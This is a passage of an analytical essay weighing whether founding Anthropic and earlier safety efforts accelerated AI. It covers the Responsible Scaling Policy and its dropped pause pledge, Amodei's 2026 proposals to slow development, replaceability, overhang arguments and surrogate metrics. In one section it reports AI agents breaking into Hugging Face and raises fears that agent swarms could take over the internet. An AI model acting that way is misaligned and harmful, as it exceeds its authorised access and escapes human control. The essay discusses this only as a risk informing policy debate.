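Amodei now wants every leading company to let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the same access as employees. If that works well, safety researchers can study the best models without owning them. In 2021 outsiders had little hope of such access, so the founders had a reasonable case for building their own models. But that case supported staying near the frontier rather than leading it, because a company three months behind its rivals can do nearly all the same safety research as the leader.

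### Claude held back in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Even Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this. Christiano estimates that ChatGPT drew attention to AI three and a half months early and so brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The first Claude existed about seven months before ChatGPT, twice as long, so by the same rough calculation, releasing it immediately might have brought powerful AI forward by two to eight weeks. That is probably too high, since nobody knows whether the early Claude would have been as successful as ChatGPT.

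This restraint can't count as a benefit of founding Anthropic, though, because without the company there would have been no Claude whose release could cause harm. It is better evidence of the founders' sincerity, since they gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market. It also shows how briefly one company's restraint can last, since Anthropic was selling Claude within months of OpenAI releasing its own chatbot.

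### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many early supporters believed that Anthropic had promised more than this. According to one critic, early investor Dustin Moskovitz thought the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. Others say its leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. When the critic asked several employees about Moskovitz's belief, some replied that the policy had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities at the time.

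The published record supports the employees on the wording. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Neither statement rules out building the world's best model. All reports of stronger promises are second-hand, and nobody has produced such a promise in writing.

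Even so, an investor who believes a company will stay behind the frontier will assume that its acceleration, *m*, is close to zero. If that belief was wrong and Anthropic's leaders knew he held it, they let him make his decision on a false premise.

In 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as an advance on the frontier. Ellen, writing in 2025, conceded that none of Anthropic's models had yet gone far beyond those of its competitors. That defence no longer holds, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as now winning the race. Amodei acknowledges "a real tension", because leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

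By September 2026 Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row, as Karpf notes, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Some of that money might otherwise have gone to other AI companies. But $81 billion can pay for a great many chips and data centres, so it will very likely affect the pace of the industry.

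Andy Matuschak, in notes titled *Anthropic*, saw this problem in the company's 2023 essay. He pointed out that the essay never discussed the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would gain enormously from going faster. He also found no explanation of why other companies would take notice of Anthropic's safety work.

### The pause commitment

The best evidence that other companies did pay attention is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

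OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. Anthropic wasn't solely responsible, because the British government had asked leading companies to describe such policies before its AI safety summit that November, though Anthropic's staff had been promoting the idea to British and American officials. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that such frameworks also became a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. This is the closest Anthropic's work has come to what its founders predicted.

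Ellen sees the same history as a defeat. He argues that other industries already had much stricter methods, such as testing a medical device for a clearly defined use before it can go on sale. Voluntary policies let AI companies look responsible while delaying such rules. Christiano, who had recently become a trustee of Anthropic, encouraged the policies in 2023 but wrote that they were no substitute for regulation.

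On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the consensus on risk that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive also told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

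The argument that a single careful company would lose too much by stopping in a race is respectable, and critics of Anthropic's founding had been making a version of it for years. But the founders' theory was that competitors would match Anthropic's safety practices. Rivals copied the form of its policy, and then Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise because they were not behaving as it had hoped. Its explanation is therefore evidence against the more ambitious version of the Race to the Top.

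Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with provisions for outside review. METR has reviewed part of one of these reports. The reports may do more good than a promise to pause that the company would have broken under pressure, because outsiders can check them. Anthropic's published history lists four more versions of the policy by 8 July, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

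In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The new version also affects staff who relied on the old policy. An employee who joined in 2021 had said publicly that he would quit if Anthropic severely or wilfully violated the policy, and someone later asked him whether version 3 counted. A company never technically violates a policy if it follows its own procedure for rewriting it, so a condition like his may never be met.

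The laws may outlast the pledge that helped inspire them, but they would be worth much less if they only required a company to follow a framework it could weaken whenever it liked. Anthropic's 2026 Public Benefit Report lists making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law" as one of five goals by which the company judges itself. That is a sensible goal, but progress towards it would not by itself show that Anthropic was responsible for that progress.

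### Ellen's charge of acceleration

Ellen's 2025 essay makes the fullest case that founding Anthropic backfired. He calls the founders "moderate accelerationists", people who repeatedly sped up AI while giving safety reasons that didn't hold up. In his account, they first scaled GPT at OpenAI and then started a company that competed on capabilities. He argues that each step shortened the time available so much that nothing else they did could make up for it.

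He also criticises Anthropic's lobbying, its defence contracts and its choice of which risks to publicise. He admits to skipping many nuances and leaving out good things that people at Anthropic have done, which he says feels unfair. He omits the details of its safety research because he thinks they hardly matter. In his view, nobody will ever be able to control a fully autonomous AI well enough to keep it safe.

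If he is right about that, the safety gains, *b*, are close to zero for Anthropic and every other company with a similar plan. Delay then lowers the total risk only if people use the time to stop building such systems altogether. Ellen believes they could, and points out that governments have banned new technologies before.

Half of his case concerns GPT-3, which predates Anthropic, so the months lost to it count against OpenAI and not against the decision to found Anthropic. They still matter for judging the founders. Ngo considers it a "notable blind spot" that Amodei's racing at OpenAI did so much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing at Anthropic.

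The employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that the essay was too one-sided to answer in detail. He said he would have left years earlier if he agreed with it. He was relying partly on information that isn't public, so outsiders can give his reply only limited weight. But he had committed in writing to leave under certain conditions and not to count his pay as a reason to stay.

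Another commenter argued more generally that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main result is that people who don't worry build it instead, and the delay is small by comparison. The commenter also thought that developing language models earlier makes progress more gradual, because the computers available are less powerful. Ellen answered that the boom had paid for more and better chips. The commenter accepted this but still expected earlier development to mean slower change later. They eventually agreed that their real disagreement was over whether practical alignment research at leading companies can succeed.

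Neither of them estimated how much Anthropic itself had sped up AI. At first it may have slowed AI a little, because OpenAI lost the people who had led GPT-3 and they needed time to build a new company. The effect today is easier to bound. Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the best AI company in a world without Anthropic would be three months behind today's frontier, Anthropic's direct acceleration is three months. For the founding to be beneficial, its safety gains must then exceed 0.15 percentage points if *r* is 0.05 percentage points of risk a month, or 1.7 points if *r* is 0.57.

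This leaves out the pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals, which is what Ellen mostly has in mind. Those rivals might be much further behind if they had not spent years trying to keep up with Anthropic. This also leaves out the work Anthropic's staff would otherwise have done for them.

### Tallinn invests and Dai declines

Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round. About a year later, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in non-voting shares. In replies to Ellen's essay, Tallinn said that the founders could easily have set up the company and raised just as much without him, perhaps on better terms. As he understood it, they didn't want venture capital firms' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He thought it plausible that having investors who cared about safety had helped with recruiting.

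Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. If AI advances faster, his shares are worth more and the world needs his donations more. This is a good hedge as long as his investments do little to speed up AI.

He still accepted that *functional decision theory* gave fair grounds for criticising him. The theory holds that people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the same way. Suppose fifty people who worry about AI are each offered the chance to invest in a new AI company or work for it. If each considers only the effect of refusing alone, all fifty accept, because each concludes that somebody else would take their place. But if they choose one policy for the whole group, refusing might deprive the company of fifty people who are hard to replace all at once.

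The criticism is weaker than Tallinn allowed when it is applied only to Anthropic's funding. If he is right that venture capitalists would have funded the company from the start, fifty worried investors could all have refused and changed very little. The criticism applies much better to the founders and early researchers, because few people in 2021 could train a model like GPT-3.

Tallinn had been thinking of Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai has proposed a decision theory of this kind himself, but he replied that he did not endorse using one here. He suspects that people's decisions differ too much for any one person to be choosing on behalf of many others.

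Dai declined to invest because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in the company's favour. These reasons apply whether or not his money would have made a difference. Tallinn said that signalling approval had given him pause too, and that he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky at the time. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined, it did not seem obviously better to him.

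### Amodei's calls for a slower race

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the rate of progress and then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

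His November essay outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training as well as releases. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models as well.

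Eli Lifland and his colleagues at AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate how long each of these steps would delay AI that can do all AI research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). For the training delay, they estimated the effect on dangerous capabilities in general. The last two columns below use the same values of *r* as before.

| Step | Median delay | Risk removed at *r* = 0.05 | Risk removed at *r* = 0.57 |
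|---|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late | 2–3 days | 0.003–0.005 points | 0.04–0.06 points |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | 0.02 points | 0.26 points |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 0.1 points | 1.1 points |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect. He calls the essay a step in the right direction, but he would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

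Supporters can argue that only a leading company could have done this. Altman and Musk responded favourably to the September essay, and Amodei notes that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to his evaluators. A company in second place would also find it harder to give up six weeks. In February Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, but by November it could accept a short delay.

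They can also argue that delaying AI by a month reduces risk more when the delay comes late than when it comes early. Suppose the founding sped up AI by three months at a time when each month lost added 0.05 percentage points of risk, and Anthropic's influence later delays AI by two months, each of which removes 0.57 points. Risk then falls by about one percentage point, even though AI still arrives a month earlier overall.

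Ngo aptly compares plans like this to an offer from someone who says the stock market is in a bubble but wants to invest your money while prices rise and sell before they fall. Success is possible, but the plan deserves great scepticism because it depends on what everyone else does and because buying makes the bubble bigger.

Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the leading company to decide how fast everyone goes. A speed limit can protect whoever is in front. The six-week delay is better evidence of good faith than the proposed law, since only Anthropic loses by it, but the loss may be small. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

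Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the underlying problem is that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's own safety practices "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the Race to the Top also works from second place, though less powerfully.

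Amodei has at least moved towards his critics on regulation. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms. Anthropic lobbied against letting the state enforce the bill before any harm had occurred, preferring to hold companies liable afterwards. It gave the amended bill lukewarm support, but the governor vetoed it. Amodei now says that liability alone is not enough and that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it.

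### What to look for in 2027

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the training delay if its progress on safety is not good enough by January. If it extends the delay while a competitor overtakes it, that will be strong evidence for the supporters' reading, because a company that cared mainly about its lead would be very unlikely to do this. Resuming on schedule would be little evidence for either reading, since we would expect it under both.

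Anthropic also plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A longer waiting period that binds the company whatever its rivals do would count in its favour. If it drops the 14-day wait because no one else has adopted one, it will have repeated what it did with its commitment to pause, and the critics will seem right about how far one careful company can restrain itself.

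The response of other companies matters more for the founders' theory. If OpenAI and Google adopt waiting periods before any law requires them, the Race to the Top will have produced something that slows its participants down. A new law would be more ambiguous evidence, because the Hugging Face break-in might have led to one without Anthropic. It would help to see what Anthropic's lobbyists do when legislators try to weaken a strict bill, as they did with SB 1047.

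Internal records from Anthropic's rivals could settle more than the evidence above. Musk's lawsuit made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders worried about DeepMind. Similar records from OpenAI and Google after 2021 would show how often their leaders sped up work on a model because of Anthropic, and how often they added a safeguard for the same reason.

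## Would someone else have done it, and is sooner worse?

Defenders of each of the six interventions say that somebody else would soon have done much the same thing. Altman said this about OpenAI before it was founded, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Christiano later said it about their own money or research. If they are right, the acceleration, *m*, is small. Some defenders add that getting AI sooner does little harm or even helps, which would make *r* small or negative. Either claim, if true, would answer most of the criticism, so critics have to rebut both.

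### How long the rivals took

An intervention that someone else would have made later still speeds AI up in the meantime, and how much later is usually a guess. The best evidence on this comes from GPT-3, because several organisations went on to build similar models.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022) identified nine similar models developed since then. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, and in May 2022 Meta released a model as large as GPT-3 that outside researchers could download. A rich laboratory therefore needed about seven months to train a similar model, and most other researchers waited two years to get access to one.

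DeepMind published its paper on Gopher a year after training the model, which made it look much slower than it was. Cottier estimated that DeepMind could have had the paper ready nine months sooner, and that OpenAI held back its GPT-3 paper by about four months. Both delays seem to have been partly deliberate, to keep powerful models from spreading before people understood the harms.

Seven months probably still underestimates the gap without OpenAI, because these rivals had seen GPT-3 work. Cottier found that the cost of computing was a significant barrier, but that open-source tools and the publicity around GPT-3 sped the rivals up. Gopher is an especially poor test of what DeepMind would have done alone, because Irving had joined from OpenAI. Anthropic may have matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, but its founders had built GPT-3 themselves.

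The rivals needed OpenAI's code much less. Cottier estimates that having it in advance would have saved the volunteer group EleutherAI about two months on its largest model, and Meta only two weeks. Seeing that a very large model was worth the money may well have saved them more time than the code would have.

ChatGPT had a more obvious replacement. Google's researchers had described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but the company let few outsiders try them. According to Fortune (2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He said it still had too many problems for people to accept it from Google. In fuller remarks published by NDTV, he compared the episode to 2006, when Google was working on video search and YouTube "came out of nowhere".

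A chief executive whose company came second has a reason to make the gap look small. Google had also been cautious with its chatbots for more than two years, and without ChatGPT it might have waited longer. It opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch, but as with GPT-3, the launch itself was part of the reason the response came so quickly.

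### Who the replacement would have been

Someone else might also have done the work differently. One commenter on *What just happened?* imagines that everyone worried about extinction had stopped, fifteen years ago, doing anything that might advance AI. Google Brain, Facebook and the universities would have carried on more slowly. When the danger was near, no head of a leading laboratory would be on record as fearing it, and campaigners would look like outsiders to the senators they were trying to persuade.

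Ngo replies that the likely replacements were often worried about extinction too. In 2022, people from AI safety were deeply involved in building ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and the first Claude. If each team went ahead because another would do it anyway, they were partly using one another as the excuse. But there was also a replacement from outside AI safety, though probably a later one, because LaMDA, the model Bard ran on, came from another part of Google.

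Suppose three safety-minded teams would release similar chatbots in January, March and May, and a company with no interest in safety would release one the following January. If only the first team holds back, the public gets a chatbot two months later. If only the second or third does, the date doesn't change. These separate effects add up to two months, but if all three teams hold back, the delay is twelve months. So each team can be right about its own effect even though the group brings the chatbot forward by much more than the sum of those effects.

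The next table compares the likely replacements in the six cases and includes the gaps discussed earlier. For a product, the gap is how long the public would have waited, which can be much longer than the resulting delay to powerful AI.

| Case | Likely replacement | Probable gap | What might have been different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warnings | Neural networks impress investors by themselves | Unknown | Fewer founders who had thought about extinction |
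| DeepMind | Google Brain and Facebook | Two or three years for its own team, less for the field | Less interest in general intelligence and its dangers |
| OpenAI | Google or another company scales up language models | Six months to three years | No charity in control, and perhaps more secrecy |
| Open Philanthropy's grant | Other donors or investors | Four months at most | No board seat for a funder worried about catastrophe |
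| RLHF and ChatGPT | Google's chatbot, or GPT-4 | A few months | Less early practice with human feedback |
| Anthropic | OpenAI and Google | About three months | No model for the other companies' safety policies |

The range is widest for OpenAI, whose case also depends most on whether someone else would have done the same. The grant is at the other extreme, because even a critic who rejects every argument that other donors would have provided the money can blame it for only a few months of acceleration.

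### Dividing the credit

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano objected to Habryka's attribution of $10 billion of AI investment to ChatGPT. He listed other influences, including OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the surprising effectiveness of the transformer. He argued that the shares credited to all influences have to add up to 100% of the variance in investment, "not 100000%", and that crediting each one on Habryka's scale would explain far more variation than there had been.

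He later corrected himself in Habryka's favour, because variances add up in this way but the sizes of effects don't. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far a quantity typically strays from its average. Suppose investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, and a hundred independent causes each push it up or down by $10 billion. In billions of dollars, the variances match:

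100 × 10² = 100² = 10,000

Some influences act in opposite directions and cancel out, so there could be a hundred causes of this size. A long list of other influences therefore neither refutes nor supports Habryka's figure.

Counterfactual effects don't have to add up to the total either. Another commenter gave the example of two co-founders, neither of whom would have started a company without the other. If the company is worth $10 million, each founder's counterfactual effect is $10 million, which adds up to $20 million. If either founder would have built the same company alone, each one's effect is zero, even though the company is still worth $10 million. Shares that add up to 100% are useful for dividing praise or blame afterwards, but someone deciding whether to go ahead needs the counterfactual effect.

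Critics of the field have nearly the opposite complaint. In a comment on *What just happened?*, one of them says the case for speeding everything up depends on "a kind of accounting fraud", in which people count the good they did as counterfactual and the harm as inevitable. Another commenter calls this ungenerous, because even a laboratory with no commercial ambitions would need models near the frontier to have much effect on safety. That may be true, but it is a reason to accept the harm, which still has to be included in the calculation.

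Suppose an intervention appears to have sped up AI by 12 months and reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points through safety research. If *r* is 0.05 points a month, the intervention raised the risk by 0.1 points overall (0.6 − 0.5). Its defenders point out that three quarters of the acceleration would have happened anyway. If they apply that discount only to the harm, the intervention lowered the risk by 0.35 points (0.15 − 0.5). But if three quarters of the safety research would also have happened anyway, it raised the risk by 0.025 points (0.15 − 0.125).

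If an intervention's harms and benefits were equally likely to have happened without it, discounting both shrinks its net effect but doesn't change the sign. Replaceability is therefore a defence only if the harms were more likely to have happened anyway than the benefits. This will often be true, since companies pay for more capable AI whoever builds it, and pay much less for research on dangers that haven't appeared yet. The defence is weakest for safety work that also improves a product, as RLHF did, because companies would have wanted that work anyway.

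### The bill for building a field

In 2026 the same dispute arose over field-building, which means recruiting, training and funding people to work on catastrophic risks. One participant suggested that, loosely speaking, earlier field-building had led to DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, he thought, its effect was probably strongly negative, though he wasn't sure the three companies should count.

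Habryka replied that anyone who counts the companies has to count the benefits as broadly. Those include a community with a long public record of worrying about AI, which people now turn to for advice on what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration, but also found it "pretty plausible" that the total effect was strongly negative. A defender of field-building, who was more confident, thought that a world without the movement would have gained little useful time and would be facing the same dangers with less understanding.

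Habryka is right that harms and benefits should be counted by the same rule, but that doesn't tell us which are larger. A commenter on Ngo's history thinks the field could have changed little by staying out of AI companies, yet still allows that it sped up AI by as much as 24 to 48 months. If each month adds 0.05 points of risk, 48 months adds 2.4 points, which a whole movement might plausibly have offset. At 0.57 points a month, it adds 27 points, and very few people would credit the movement with reducing risk by that much.

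The defender also argued that new programmes will speed up AI much less than the old ones did, because so much money now comes from people with no interest in catastrophic risk. This is convincing for the average recruit, so a bad record wouldn't by itself be enough reason to reject the next grant. Habryka thinks it matters more where the programmes send people. He expects programmes to do harm if they lead mostly to jobs where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and to do good if they help others understand the situation accurately.

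### Why an earlier start might slow the dangerous part

Defenders of the overhang argument accept that working on AI now makes powerful AI arrive sooner. They argue that people will then build it with fewer and more expensive chips, so progress will be slower once AI becomes dangerous. Christiano would much rather see the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a company already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

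An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a nearly dangerous model becomes fully dangerous with 100 times as much computing. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles each year. Companies can raise their spending on a single training run tenfold in a year, up to a maximum of $100 billion.

With an early start, the first nearly dangerous model costs $10 billion. Spending can rise only tenfold from there, so the other factor of ten has to come from cheaper computing. At one doubling of computing per dollar each year, that takes about 3.3 years.

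With a late start, nobody builds that model until its cost has fallen to $1 billion, 3.3 years later. Spending then has plenty of room to grow. Computing rises twentyfold a year because spending grows tenfold and prices halve, so it reaches 100 times its starting level in about 1.5 years.

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly dangerous AI | year 0 | year 3.3 |
| Fully dangerous AI | year 3.3 | year 4.9 |
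| Time between the two | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |

The early start brings dangerous AI forward by about a year and a half, but gives people nearly two more years with systems that are close to dangerous. Let *w* be the number of ordinary years of safety work that one year with such systems is worth. The early start is better if

3.3*w* > 3.3 + 1.5*w*,

which is true when *w* is a little under 2 or higher. Christiano thinks that the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to posing a risk, since only those can show interesting forms of deception. He also points out that people did very little to reduce AI risk in a typical week of 2018, so losing one of those weeks cost little. If he is right, *w* could easily be 5 or 10, and *r* would be negative in this example.

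### When the ceiling moves

The result depends on the $100 billion ceiling. If the early successes impress investors so much that companies can spend $1 trillion on a training run, AI also goes from nearly dangerous to fully dangerous in 1.5 years under the early start. Dangerous AI then arrives 3.3 years sooner, with no extra time to study it.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this is roughly what happened. He cites a finding that five technology companies now spend more on capital investment than the world invests in oil and natural gas production. A defender of the overhang argument conceded that impressive demonstrations could undermine it by attracting money for hardware. Another commenter replied that chip factories are already at capacity, so more money can't produce more chips quickly. That limit may hold for a few years, but high prices give investors a strong reason to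 add capacity.

Ngo complains more broadly that people in AI safety used overhangs to excuse speeding up whichever input they worked on. Some defended faster algorithms by arguing that hardware would limit progress, and others defended more investment or public attention by arguing that something else would. He mentions safety advocates who worked on getting American visas for AI researchers, and people considering a European AI project because they like European values. He calls this pattern a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limit is always whatever nobody in AI safety has yet decided to work on. Each argument might be sound on its own, but they can't all be sound together, because an early start slows later progress only if some input remains scarce.

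The argument is also weaker if AI can improve itself mainly through better software. Suppose nearly dangerous systems find the last hundredfold improvement themselves, and that this takes six months with the early start's chips but three months with the late start's cheaper chips. The early start then gains three months near the danger and loses more than three years before it, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 13.

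Some commenters defend the overhang argument even here, because software alone will still improve more slowly with fewer chips. That is true in the example too. But one critic answered that automated AI research now seems likely to arrive in the next two or three years, during the steepest growth in hardware. If so, the attempts to use up the overhang were about as badly timed as they could be. Sam Marks, who defends much of the field's record, says the overhang arguments "seem bad or half-baked in retrospect".

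Ngo does not expect such a software-driven leap himself, but he says that many people who relied on the overhang argument, including Christiano, now take the possibility seriously. They can reasonably change their minds, but if they do, the acceleration they once excused looks much more harmful, and they ought to say so.

### Which months are lost

Christiano's view that safety work is worth more near dangerous systems can hold without the overhang argument, but it then supports a different conclusion. In a comment on Ngo's history, the LessWrong user Raemon argued that companies will work on obvious problems whenever they appear. If AI arrives two years sooner, so do the obvious problems, and people have the same amount of time to solve them but two fewer years to work on problems that are harder to see.

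Someone pointed out in a reply that Raemon was using two standards of obviousness. A problem can be obvious enough for a company to assign a team to it without being obvious enough for the world to stop until the team succeeds. If nobody is going to stop, early work on the problem could still help. This is a good objection to the claim that commercially useful safety work is worthless, but it doesn't much weaken Raemon's account of the lost years.

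That account suggests that the harm from an acceleration depends on when it happens. Some preparation, such as learning how models deceive people, requires capable systems to study. Other preparation, such as developing theory, training researchers and negotiating treaties, mostly needs calendar time. An acceleration in 2014 makes the whole sequence happen earlier, which leaves less calendar time but doesn't necessarily shorten the period when systems are nearly dangerous. An acceleration during that period leaves less time for both kinds of preparation.

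The low value of *r* used in this reference therefore suits the early cases better, and the high value suits a race between companies whose systems are already automating AI research. A month of acceleration attributed to DeepMind's founding probably did less harm than a month of acceleration caused by Anthropic now. Early acceleration can still do a lot of harm if it attracts money that speeds up the later stages too, as critics say ChatGPT did.

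### One acceleration, several charges

The six cases also helped cause one another. The early warnings helped DeepMind reach its first investors and shaped how Altman thought about AI. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who then backed OpenAI. OpenAI took Open Philanthropy's money and employed the people who developed RLHF. It later lost Irving to DeepMind and the leaders of the GPT-3 project to Anthropic.

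Suppose OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by 12 months. If OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and DeepMind would not have existed without the warnings, then the full 12 months depended on each of the three. Adding up their separate effects gives 36 months, although AI arrived only 12 months sooner.

Uncertainty about the links reduces the overcount but doesn't remove it. Suppose there was an even chance that OpenAI would have existed without DeepMind, and an even chance that DeepMind would have existed without the warnings. The expected number of months attributed to each is then 12 for OpenAI, 6 for DeepMind and 3 for the warnings, which still adds up to 21. The three chatbot teams were the opposite case, because their separate effects added up to less than their joint effect.

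Safety gains can be counted twice in the same way. If Anthropic's research reduces the risk, OpenAI's founders can claim some credit for hiring and training the researchers, and DeepMind's founders can claim a smaller share for prompting OpenAI's founding. Anyone who traces the harm back along this chain must do the same for these gains.

An ex ante judgement should include only the links that people could have foreseen. Bostrom had named the attention hazard before he published *Superintelligence*, so it's fair to ask whether he gave it enough weight. It is much less fair to expect Hassabis in 2010 to foresee that selling his company would lead a disappointed bidder to help found a rival, which would produce a third company. By 2021, though, Anthropic's founders had seen two laboratories begin as safer alternatives and end up racing, and had worked at one of them.

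## Measures that could score a decision before the outcome is known

Doctors face a milder version of this problem. They want to know whether a drug saves lives long before there is enough survival data, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. Statisticians call such a measure a *surrogate* and have spent decades working out when to trust one. Their results are useful for AI safety, where decisions can't wait for the outcome.

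### When an early measure can stand in for the outcome

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. Once you know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing whether the patient was treated should not improve your prediction of the outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits this test into two requirements. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no hidden factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome.

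A surrogate can correlate closely with the outcome and still fail this test. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

Economists often combine several early measures, since each one they add leaves fewer ways for the treatment to affect the outcome unnoticed. Susan Athey and colleagues call the combination a *surrogate index*. It starts from past cases in which the long-run outcome, *Y*, is already known. If *S* stands for the early measures and *X* for what was known beforehand, then

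**index(*S*, *X*) = average *Y* among past cases with the same *S* and *X***

Researchers then run a new experiment, record *S* for each person and look up that person's index. The estimated long-run effect is the average index of the treated people minus that of the untreated people. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this: treatment is as good as random among people with the same *X*, Prentice's condition holds, and the link between early measures and outcome is the same in the new cases as in the old ones.

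Netflix could check an index of this kind because its outcomes arrive quickly. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the conclusions from 14 days of data with the effects Netflix measured on day 63. The two matched about 95% of the time, although the index missed at least a fifth of the changes that the later results would have justified launching. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a similar check against 18 months of revenue. The index did well, but a policy chosen to maximise revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the existing one.

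Nobody can run this check for advanced AI, because there are no past cases with known outcomes from which to learn how much weight to give each early measure.

### How a laboratory could improve the proxy and worsen the outcome

The heart drugs are an example of the *surrogate paradox*. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the main form of the paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

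Suppose that founding a laboratory raises the amount of safety research by 1 unit, and that each unit improves the final outcome by 0.3. The laboratory also speeds up AI, which worsens the outcome by 0.5. The total effect is

1 × 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2

Someone who counts only safety research will see it rise, believe correctly that research helps, and conclude wrongly that the laboratory helped.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In this example, they require that the laboratory not reduce safety research, that more research go with better outcomes, and that, for any given amount of research, the outcome be no worse with the laboratory than without it. The example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because with research held constant the laboratory still makes the outcome worse by 0.5.

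Measuring acceleration as well would expose the problem, but somebody would still have to supply the 0.3 and the 0.5. If faster progress subtracted only 0.2, the same measurements would give a total of +0.1. The weight on acceleration is *r* in the scoring formula, and nobody can observe it.

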